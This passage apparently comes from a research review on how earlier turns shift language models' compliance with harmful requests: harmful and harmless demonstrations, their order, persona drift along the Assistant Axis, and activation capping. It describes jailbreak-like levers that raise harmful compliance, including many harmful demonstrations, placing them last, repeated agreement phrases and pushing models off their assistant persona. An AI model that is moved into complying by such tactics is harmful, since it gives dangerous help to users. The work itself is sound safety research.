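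The next step was to hold the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and add harmless ones. Dai and Patel summarised the results with the equation

logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

where logit P is the log odds that the model complies. The harmful-count hypothesis requires β₂ to be zero. A positive β₂ means that harmless answers raise harmful compliance, and a negative one means that they lower it.

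Gemma's β₂ is −0.201. If it complied half the time with no harmless demonstrations, adding 32 of them would lower its compliance rate to 33%. The demonstrations raise log(N_b + 1) from 0 to log 33, which is about 3.50, so the log odds of complying fall by 0.201 × 3.50 = 0.70, and the odds fall from 1:1 to about 1:2. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each model.

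| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | What 50% becomes after 32 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 53% |

The increase for GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but tiny. At this model's typical compliance rate of around 10%, 32 harmless demonstrations would add about one percentage point. The equation also assumes diminishing returns. Because it uses logarithms, the first harmless demonstration accounts for a fifth of the effect of all 32, but another curve might fit the data equally well.

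Llama's results are the most striking evidence against a general rule. After 48 harmless and 16 harmful demonstrations, it complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no earlier conversation, even though the assistant had answered every request in the demonstrations. This agrees with Jordan's finding that a harmless question and answer lowered compliance in all nine models tested.

It is less clear why harmless answers lower compliance. Dai and Patel suggest that these answers reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. A simpler possibility is that compliance falls because the conversation is longer. They didn't rule this out, since they made no comparison with neutral text of the same length. But the harmless answers can't have worked by moving the harmful demonstrations further from the final request. The harmless demonstrations came first by default, so the harmful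 ones stayed right before the request however many were added.

This default order may also hide part of the effect. If recent text has more influence than distant text, Dai and Patel put the harmless answers where they would matter least. The coefficients may therefore understate the reduction in Llama and Gemma, and harmless answers might still affect OLMo in another position.

### What preference training changed

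OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from several stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when its response to harmless answers changed. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The next is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

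| OLMo-3.1-32B after | β₂ | What 50% becomes after 32 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 58% |
| Preference training | −0.011 (not significant) | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, earlier harmless answers did make OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests. Something like the general rule was present at that stage but gone after preference training. Reinforcement learning lowered the overall compliance rate but did not change the effect of harmless answers.

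The preference method used for OLMo, direct preference optimisation, may explain the change. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, give the quantity that it minimises, on average over the training pairs. With k for the constant they call β, it is

−log σ( k log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − k log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here x is the request, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π is the model being trained, π_ref is a copy of it from before this stage, and σ turns log odds into a probability. The quantity shrinks as training makes y_w more likely relative to y_l than it was under π_ref.

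Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, but never shows it that answering a particular harmful request would have been wrong. A preference pair can show this by marking a refusal as better than an answer to the same request. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers another language model, says that such contrasts teach a model which categories of requests warrant refusal. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo's model family, the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. A model trained on such contrasts might learn to rely more on the content of a request and less on how cooperative the conversation has been.

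This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The stages differ in data as well as method, so the pairs themselves may not be responsible. Dai and Patel measured only behaviour, so they leave open what changed inside the model. They also had intermediate copies only of OLMo, so we don't know which part of training left Llama and Gemma with clearly negative coefficients instead of ones near zero.

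Still, this result points in the same direction as Ren and Wang's test with swapped labels, in which only some base models kept the benefit of repetition. Both results suggest that models may start with a tendency toward priming in the narrow sense and that later training may suppress it.

### Recency, wording and rarity

If compliance were primed the way sentence structure is, recent answers should have more influence than distant ones, similar wording should strengthen the effect, and answering a request that the model normally refuses should have an especially large effect. Dai and Patel did not set out to test these predictions, but their results are relevant to all three.

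An experiment on recency used 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations and changed only their order. Compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, intermediate when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful demonstrations last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, order changed compliance by at most two points.

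The recency prediction therefore holds in three of the four models, but the pattern doesn't look like gradual fading. Compliance was nearly the same when the harmful demonstrations were in the middle, 16 harmless exchanges before the final request, as when they came first, 32 exchanges before it. Either the influence of the harmful answers had already faded after 16 exchanges, or the harmless answers next to the final request were lowering compliance by themselves.

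The design can't separate these explanations, because moving the harmful answers back always moves harmless ones forward. Harmless answers had no significant effect in OLMo, which also had the smallest spread of the three, as we would expect if the spread combined both influences. Using neutral fillers, as Sinclair and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

The recency effect also has exceptions. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied slightly more often when the harmful ones came first (19.7%) than when the two kinds alternated (16.7%). With 48 harmful and 16 harmless, Gemma complied more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). Even without exceptions, a recency effect would be weak evidence for priming, because the latest turns of a conversation are usually the best guide to what the user wants now.

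The harmless rewrites kept the sentence structure of harmful requests, so if similar wording made models comply again, the rewrites should have raised harmful compliance more than ordinary chat did. Dai and Patel found the same trends with both, and also with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They conclude that the effect depends on whether the demonstrated request was really harmful. However, the rewrites did not match the final requests one by one, so this is only a rough test of shared wording between prime and target.

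The wording of the replies did affect compliance, but the direction differed between models. When every demonstrated answer began with the same phrase of agreement, compliance rose by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and fell by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Priming predicts the rise, since the phrase gives the model more to repeat, but it doesn't predict the fall. Dai and Patel suggest that the repeated phrase may make Gemma more cautious or disrupt the way it normally answers.

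The rarity prediction comes from the inverse frequency effect, which Jumelet and colleagues found in how language models process sentences. Under the error-driven rule, each answer adds η(1 − p) to the log odds, where p is the chance of an answer with no earlier conversation. An answer to a harmless request adds only about 0.01η. For harmful requests to Gemma, p averages about 0.22, so an answer adds about 0.78η. Harmful answers should therefore have a much larger effect than harmless ones, and they do in Gemma, Llama and OLMo.

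The rule wrongly predicts the effect of harmless answers. Thirty-two of them should raise the log odds by up to 0.32η, but they lowered the log odds by 0.6 in Llama and 0.7 in Gemma. No version of the rule allows an answer to lower the log odds. Of the four models, only OLMo's final version behaves roughly as error-driven priming predicts, with a clear effect from harmful answers and almost none from harmless ones.

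A comparison between models also counts against the idea that more unexpected answers change a model's behaviour more. GPT-OSS-20B was the least likely to answer a harmful request without earlier examples, so harmful answers should have been the most unexpected for it and changed its behaviour most, but they changed it least. This evidence is weak because the models had different training, and Dai and Patel suspect that GPT-OSS-20B's developers trained it specifically to resist many harmful demonstrations. A better test would use one model and mild requests, such as Jordan's opinion questions, some of which the model answers often and others rarely.

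### Copying a format without complying

The research on copying heads suggested that models would repeat the form of earlier replies more readily than the decision to answer. To compare the two, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with a fixed opening, either the neutral label "Answer:" or the phrase of agreement. They counted how often the model's reply to the final harmful request began with that opening.

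Llama often refused while still copying the form of the earlier answers. After 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations, 86.9% of its refusals began with "Answer:". Its use of this label stayed between 86% and 92% across different mixtures of demonstrations, while the change in its compliance ranged from a 10.5-point fall to a 17-point rise, depending on the earlier requests.

Gemma, by contrast, became much more compliant but used "Answer:" in less than 3% of its replies. It copied the phrase of agreement in 52.1% of its compliant replies and 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo was in between, copying the phrase in 54% to 70% of compliant replies and 15% to 18% of refusals, depending on the mixture. GPT-OSS-20B generally gave a standard refusal and used neither opening.

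The comparison between Llama and Gemma suggests that models that copy more of the form of earlier answers don't also pick up more of the compliance, as they should if one copying process carried both. Llama's use of a label like "Answer:" is good evidence of priming in the narrow sense, or at least of learning a format, because the label has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. But that priming did not determine whether the model complied.

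About half of Llama's refusals (51.5%) began with the phrase of agreement, so the model could copy the opening of earlier replies and then refuse. Copying may still have had some influence, because adding the phrase raised Llama's compliance.

Dai and Patel infer that once Gemma is going to refuse, it discards the format it has picked up. The percentages are consistent with this, but they don't show the order of events inside the model. Gemma's training may instead have taught it a few fixed ways of refusing, none of which begins with a copied label. Either way, Gemma's refusals seem largely protected from the copying that affects its answers.

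### Is each answer a piece of evidence?

We can also understand these results by treating each demonstration as evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed this explanation for in-context learning in general in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their example begins "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". An occupation would also fit, but the earlier sentences indicate that the text is listing nationalities.

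Xie and colleagues call the hidden thing that ties a text together a concept. For a list of possible concepts c, the prediction is

P(output | context) = Σ P(output | c, context) × P(c | context),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Each example changes P(c | context), the probability of each concept, and so changes the prediction. Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning follows from this under simplifying assumptions about the training text, and they reproduced it in small networks trained on artificial data.

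Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the idea to characters. They asked models whether they would say various statements, after a series of yes-or-no answers from a particular character, such as one who believes that life has no meaning. Their formula for the odds o that the model is playing character c after context x is

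log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. The term a·m is the effect of adding a steering vector of strength m, and is zero when no vector is added.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The model starts with a 2% chance of answering in character. After 4 examples the log odds are −2 and the chance is 12%. It reaches 50% after 16 examples and 88% after 36. So behaviour can change slowly at first and then quickly, although nothing special happens at the point where it speeds up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the averages in data Bigelow and colleagues had held back.

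The same reasoning can explain why harmless answers reduce compliance. Imagine only two concepts, an ordinary assistant and one that answers anything. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the second concept by

P(demonstration | answers anything) / P(demonstration | ordinary assistant).

An answered harmful request is much more likely in a conversation with an assistant that answers anything than with an ordinary one, so it greatly raises the odds that the assistant answers anything. An answered harmless request is common with both, but if users mostly bring harmless requests to ordinary assistants, it will be slightly less likely with one that answers anything. A difference of about 2% per demonstration would halve the odds after 32 demonstrations (0.978^32 ≈ 0.49), much as 32 harmless demonstrations do in Gemma.

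The Bayesian account explains this too easily, because if the harmless answers had raised compliance, we could have chosen a ratio slightly above 1. We can test the account only if we set the ratios in advance, and finding a curve that fits well doesn't set them. Arora and colleagues compared four curves on data from seven chat-trained models. Their Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.163, and the three curves without a Bayesian justification had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but say that they have not proved it.

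The account does help identify what training changed, since training could lower a concept's starting odds or change how much a demonstration counts as evidence for it. Arora and colleagues found that unsafe behaviours had lower starting odds in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the base version, but enough examples could still bring them back. In their small artificial models, preference training altered what the models had learned about each concept more than supervised fine-tuning did. OLMo's β₂ fits this second result because it describes the effect of harmless evidence rather than the starting odds. Arora and colleagues did not mix harmless and harmful demonstrations, so their comparison of the two Llama models could not have detected a change in this effect.

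Order is a more serious difficulty. If demonstrations are interchangeable evidence, a Bayesian learner should reach the same conclusion from them in any order, but the 35-point spread in Gemma shows that order had a large effect. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related requirement on artificial data with models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They let a model extend a sequence with its own predictions, which contain no new information, and checked whether its later predictions stayed the same on average. The predictions drifted over long sequences, and Falck and colleagues reject the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

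Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction but not a good approximation of it. On simple sequences of symbols, two Qwen2.5 models came within a few hundredths of a bit of the ideal prediction after 256 examples. They add that order should be irrelevant only where it carries no meaning. Order usually carries meaning in a conversation, because people change the subject and change their minds. A learner that allowed for this would give recent turns more weight, so recency alone can't show whether earlier answers act as evidence or as priming.

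The requirement that Falck and colleagues tested could be more useful because it applies to a model's own earlier answers and refusals. Suppose a model answers each of two similar requests 20% of the time. If it answers the second 60% of the time after answering the first, it should answer the second only 10% of the time after refusing the first, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. The model's own reply adds no new information on average, so the increases and decreases have to cancel out.

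Error-driven priming has a similar balance. If the model answers with probability p, an answer raises the log odds of answering again by η(1 − p) and a refusal lowers them by ηp, so the average change is zero. Residual activation has no such balance. If every reply shifts the log odds by the same amount towards another reply of its kind, a model that usually refuses will refuse more and more. An experimenter could check this with mild requests and the model's own replies. Scripted replies would not work because they don't occur at the rate the model would produce them.

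That similarity suggests that evidence and priming may be compatible explanations. Psychologists have described human priming in the same terms. In *Rapid Expectation Adaptation during Syntactic Comprehension*, Fine, Jaeger and colleagues (2013) had people read sentences such as "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid", in which most readers first mistake "warned" for the main verb. With practice, readers found this structure easier but became slower at the ordinary structure, in which "warned" is the main verb. Fine and colleagues argue that every sentence gives readers evidence about which structures to expect, and that as they come to expect one structure more, they expect its alternatives less.

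*Cross-linguistic syntactic priming as rational expectation for syntactic repetition* (Xu and Zeng, 2024) supports an account of priming in which readers learn how much repetition to expect. Two groups of Chinese learners of English read the same number of sentences with a certain structure, one group close together and the other spread out. The group that read them close together later showed more priming. Neither residual activation nor implicit learning predicts this difference, because both groups had the same amount of exposure.

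For structural priming, the Bayesian account describes what the repetition achieves, while residual activation and attention heads are possible mechanisms for it. The account is an alternative to priming in the narrow sense only when someone specifies the hidden concept. If the concept is "the assistant answers", updating on it would look like a general tendency to repeat answering, and Dai and Patel's results count against that in all the finished models except perhaps GPT-OSS-20B. If the concept is "harmful requests get answers here", it fits Llama, Gemma and OLMo much better, but then the earlier answers matter because of what they imply.

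The concept could still be about the assistant, such as the character it is playing, or about the user, such as what the user wants and expects. Every harmful demonstration contains evidence of both, since it shows an assistant that answers and a user who keeps asking.

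## Does the assistant's persona drift instead?

When an assistant answers a harmful request, the answer may be evidence of the assistant's character. On the persona account, the model then continues as a reckless or unusually frank character, who is more likely to answer the next request too.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view, which other writers had been developing since 2022. Much of its evidence comes from training. A model that learns to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests may also start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only in the first. The persona account differs most from priming in the narrow sense here, because it holds that an act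 matters for what it implies about whoever performed it. If the same holds within a conversation, an answer that the developer has explicitly permitted should have little effect on later compliance, since the ordinary Assistant would have given it too.

The persona account is hard to test because it is so flexible. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its reasoning that it does, but then began its reply with "No". Few characters in human writing behave like that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two beliefs about the Assistant, that it says no to trick questions and that it knows arithmetic. They may be right, but this kind of explanation can be made to fit almost any behaviour. To test the account, we need a measure of the current character that doesn't depend on the behaviour we want to explain.

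### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they swapped the latest user message for a test question and scored the reply with a short program. Across 200 conversations, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 drifted significantly from its instruction within eight rounds. It also gradually adopted its partner's instruction.

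Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the instruction was weakening. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the instruction dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within each reply. They acknowledge that this shows only that the two declines occur together.

Their chatbots drifted from an instruction, whereas the persona account of compliance concerns drift from the trained Assistant. These two kinds of drift can move a model in opposite directions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that later research found models gradually stop following users' instructions and return to their default manner. A model that drops an assigned role in this way becomes more like the Assistant, and presumably more likely to refuse.

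### Building the Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues published a way to measure drift from the Assistant itself. For *The Assistant Axis*, they had three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions, and another model checked which answers were really in character. The researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one vector for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, then computed

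v = (average for the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors).

The vector v is the Assistant Axis. Projecting any later reply's activations onto v gives the reply's position on the axis, which is high when the model resembles the Assistant and low when it resembles the other characters.

Subtracting the averages of any two groups gives a direction, so the formula alone doesn't show that the axis means much. A stronger sign is that the researchers found a similar direction without using the Assistant, by looking for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another. Its cosine similarity to v (1 for identical directions) was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Bards and ghosts were at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end.

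Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding multiples of it to the activations. Without steering, Qwen playing an economist still said it was a language model from Alibaba. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character. They usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly. In their compliance experiments, Meincke and colleagues and Dai and Patel counted anything short of a refusal as compliance, so their scores could miss much of a shift along this axis.

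The axis is also only one way of measuring character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as unique. In that experiment, some internal features were almost inactive when the model answered as the Assistant, yet steering with them still moved the model along the scale. Successful steering with a feature therefore doesn't show that it moves a model in an ordinary conversation.

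### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested three models in four kinds of simulated conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

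Neither conversation length nor the number of requests the model granted can explain the difference. A coding assistant complies turn after turn, yet its persona barely drifts. This counts against the idea that repeated compliance weakens the Assistant persona, but the persona account predicts it, because ordinary help is in character. The persona account also fits Dai and Patel's finding that harmless demonstrations reduced harmful compliance in two of their models.

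Models drifted furthest from the Assistant persona when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings or describe their experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Technical questions, practical how-to questions and editing requests kept them close to it. A user can therefore cause drift without first getting the model to answer anything it would normally refuse.

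### Does drift build on itself?

If earlier compliance matters because it changes the character, the change has to last until the next request. Let x_t be the position of the model's reply at turn t, and u_t the user message just before it. In a simple momentum account, each message moves the model a step from where it was:

x_t = x_(t−1) + g(u_t).

If the model has no momentum, only the latest message counts:

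x_t = f(u_t).

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the next reply. The summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in its change from the previous reply. Under simple momentum, the summaries should have predicted the change well, so the results look much more like the second equation.

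These results don't rule out a weaker kind of persistence, in which part of the old position carries over. The calculation used only the latest message as a predictor, so detecting persistence would require adding the previous reply's position and checking whether the prediction improved. Part of the high R² may also come from differences between kinds of conversation, such as therapy and coding, since a message's content usually reveals which kind it belongs to. Earlier replies could also matter through their effect on the user. An intimate reply may invite an intimate message, which then keeps the model away from the Assistant persona.

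In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found what looks like strong momentum. They gave three models sequences of questions that models often refuse, arranged so that neighbouring questions were similar. The models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal and about a third of the time after an answer. The latest reply had by far the most influence, but the two before it also had some.

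However, similar questions tend to get similar replies even from a model whose replies don't depend on the earlier conversation. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the same question after a refusal and after an answer. On one set of questions, the refusal rate was only 17 percentage points higher after a refusal, and on the other it was 5 points higher. The earlier gap of nearly 60 points was an average over three models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of that gap came from the questions. The remaining effect may not come entirely from the earlier replies either. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the previous reply could differ only if something before it in the conversation also differed.

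### From drift to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model that has moved away from the Assistant persona is more likely to comply with harmful requests. In the first turn of each two-turn conversation, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received a harmful request. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model.

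The model had first answered a harmless question in every case, so neither priming by an earlier harmful answer nor priming by answering in general can explain the differences. But the correlation doesn't show that the first reply caused the second. The instruction to play the role was still in the context and could have shaped both replies. Removing the instruction but keeping the first reply would test whether that reply has an effect of its own.

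A correlation of this size also leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant makes it possible for the model to play other characters, and whether it complies depends on which one it plays.

Lu and colleagues got closer to a causal test with activation capping, which prevents a model from moving too far from the Assistant. At selected layers they replaced the activation h with

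h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. Ordinary steering pushes every activation, but capping leaves a model alone while it is behaving like the Assistant.

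Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that asked Qwen or Llama to play a harmful character. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised a few scores. The researchers chose the best setting after trying many on these same tests, so the figures may be a little optimistic.

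This is good evidence that character can cause harmful compliance when a prompt explicitly assigns the character, though even on those prompts about 40% of the harmful answers remained after capping. Nobody seems to have tried capping on a conversation whose only unusual feature is an earlier answer.

One case study in *The Assistant Axis* follows Qwen through a series of answers. A user told Qwen to play a broker who dealt in inside information, and its position on the axis dropped as it began to fulfil unethical requests. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, Qwen was back in the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful request about half the time, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. If each answer simply made another more likely, Qwen should have become less likely to refuse.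 This is a single conversation, but it shows that a model can move back towards the Assistant while it continues to answer.

### A quick reset in long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a real coding session of 1,242 user turns. They copied the session at 12 points and asked each model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model would typically say it had no personal preferences when its context held meaningless filler of the same length, but after the real session it might simply choose Python. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant's manner. Scores were at least 0.30 lower after the real session in 17 of the 23 models.

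The shift appeared early and didn't build up. In a larger test on 57 sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real session. These results are hard to reconcile with a persona that changes gradually through its own actions. They fit better with a model picking up the style of whatever text it has been reading, which for most of the 23 models was another model's work.

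The size of the effect depends on the judge. In the larger test, the main judge's scores fell by about 0.17 on average, while another judge's rose slightly. The effect also varies widely between models. Among those that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6's by 0.01. Strong drift did not always go with a rise in compliance after a refusal in Jordan's experiment. Opus 5 had the largest rise, but Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly and its compliance fell. The benchmark measures manner, and a model can name a favourite language without becoming any more likely to answer a harmful request.

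A short exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual manner. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a one-line command. To see how much the content mattered, Ding and colleagues also inserted exchanges of the same shape about other things. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 over ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Score (0–3) |
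|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with example command | 2.91 |
| The same instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and nearly half of the improvement. Recency priming could explain that part, because each exchange added a few terse, businesslike replies to the context. It can't easily explain the rest, because the reminder worked much better than the other exchanges and its effect showed no sign of fading over 20 further turns in Sonnet 4.5.

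The pattern was different for output format. Ding and colleagues asked Sonnet 5 for data in strict formats that none of the inserted exchanges had demonstrated. It followed the formats 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 95% right after the reminder and 97% right after the exchange about unit conversions. About 100 messages later, the last two rates had fallen to 85% and 82%. The content of the inserted exchange made little difference, and the exchange's effect faded, as one would expect from recency priming.

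So the quick reset fits both accounts, for different parts of the behaviour. Format seems to follow recent examples, whereas manner seems to depend more on what the model has been told about itself. Even the manner is weak evidence for a change of character. If the model's recent context states that it has no aesthetic preferences, no new persona is needed to explain why it answers that it has no favourite language.

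Ding and colleagues also tried to restore the manner of Qwen 3 32B's answers by steering the model along the Assistant Axis. Its activations moved back towards the Assistant, but the judge's scores fell slightly. They steered at only one layer, and capping activations at several might have worked better. Still, a model's position on the axis can evidently change without a matching change in the manner of its answers.

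### When two models talk

Self-reinforcement should be easiest to see in a conversation between two copies of one model, since everything after the opening resembles the model's own writing. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.

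Copies of the same model started from similar replies and, whatever the topic, ended in a region characteristic of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. The models' opinions did not become steadily more extreme, as they might have if every statement had strengthened the next. But some conversations do escalate. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic, almost wordless messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerated the other's positive tone.

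When two different models talked, each usually moved towards the region where its partner normally ended up. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the partner and 1 means moving all the way there, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. The models also moved a long way in other directions, so moving towards each other was only part of the change.

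The other party's text can therefore pull a model away from its usual manner, as the persona account predicts. If something similar affects refusals, deleting the model's own earlier replies would leave part of the effect in place. But repeating a partner's style also resembles structural priming, and GPT-4o picked up its partner's grammar in conversations that Kandra and colleagues studied. These debates can't show whether a model adopts a character and then writes in its style, or copies the style and so comes to resemble the character.

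### Where persona and priming disagree

An experimenter could separate the two accounts by scripting an earlier reply to a mildly objectionable request, then varying whether the reply answers the request and whose manner it is written in. The opening request would stay the same throughout. The table shows how each kind of reply should affect the chance that the model answers a similar request afterwards, compared with a neutral placeholder.

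| Earlier reply | Priming | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the Assistant's careful manner | Rises | Rises a little |
| Answers as a reckless character | Rises | Rises a lot |
| Refuses in the Assistant's careful manner | Falls | Falls or stays level |
| Refuses as a reckless character, out of boredom | Falls | May rise |

The accounts differ most clearly in the last row, the bored refusal. Under the priming account, it should make another refusal more likely, as any refusal would. Under the persona account, it suggests a character who has no objection to the request and might answer the next one. Jordan's finding that some refusals are followed by more compliance is similar, but the models in that experiment refused in their usual character.

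The priming and persona drift accounts can be partly compatible. Bigelow and colleagues' formula offers one way to combine them, since steering and examples both add to the log odds that the model is playing a character. In the earlier calculation, the model needed 16 examples to reach a 50% chance. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log odds would reduce this to 4. Examples and steering can then substitute for each other, as we would expect if both work by changing the character.

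Priming in the narrow sense could also lead to persona drift. A model that attends heavily to its earlier replies may reuse their phrases and tone just because they are in the context. Once it has written a few sentences in a reckless tone, those sentences are evidence of a reckless character, and a model playing that character may comply with a request that copying alone would not have led it to answer. Marks and colleagues describe a similar process within a single reply, in which a model that has begun to comply infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

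Activation capping could show how much of the effect comes from persona drift. An experimenter would measure the log odds of compliance after an earlier answer and after an earlier refusal, with and without the cap. Both histories are needed because capping may reduce harmful answers even when nothing comes before the request. If the cap removed most of the difference between the two histories, the effect would come largely from the model's distance from the Assistant. If the difference remained, copying would be a better explanation, although the character might still have changed in a way that the axis can't detect, as with the angel and the demon.

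## Is the model following what the conversation tells it to do?

On the instruction-following account, the model uses earlier turns to infer what the user wants, what the setting permits and what an ambiguous request means. It then answers as it would have if someone had stated this at the start. Earlier compliance could therefore make later compliance more likely without any copying or change in the assistant's character.

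We can state the account more exactly. Let H be the conversation so far, and let i be one possible interpretation of the request, covering both what the user wants and what is allowed. Then

P(answer | H, request) = Σ P(answer | i, request) × P(i | H, request),

where the sum runs over all the interpretations. This has the same form as the Bayesian formula for in-context learning, except that the hidden thing concerns the user and the setting. The history H does not appear in the first factor, so it can affect the answer only by changing the interpretation. If the request already makes completely clear what is wanted and allowed, having answered before should make no further difference. Priming in the narrow sense predicts that it still would.

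### What authority does an earlier answer have?

The account has to explain why the assistant's own answers matter, since they are not instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks the sources of instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System messages from OpenAI come next, then developers, then users, then guidelines, which the context can implicitly override. The assistant's own messages rank last, along with tool outputs and quoted text, under the label "No Authority". OpenAI also tells the assistant not to let lower-ranked text, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-ranked principles.

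That version dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to the ranking, though both mention small edits without listing them. A set of tests OpenAI published in March 2026 quotes the rule about which instructions the assistant must follow. The rule lists only instructions from the system, developers and users.

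An earlier answer can still matter because a user's instruction may depend on it. In one of the Spec's examples, the assistant proposes flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a $4,000 budget for a business trip to London, then asks whether this sounds right. The user's yes makes the plan binding. OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that earlier context is still relevant when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject. And because context can override guidelines, a request to talk like a realistic pirate makes swearing acceptable in later replies.

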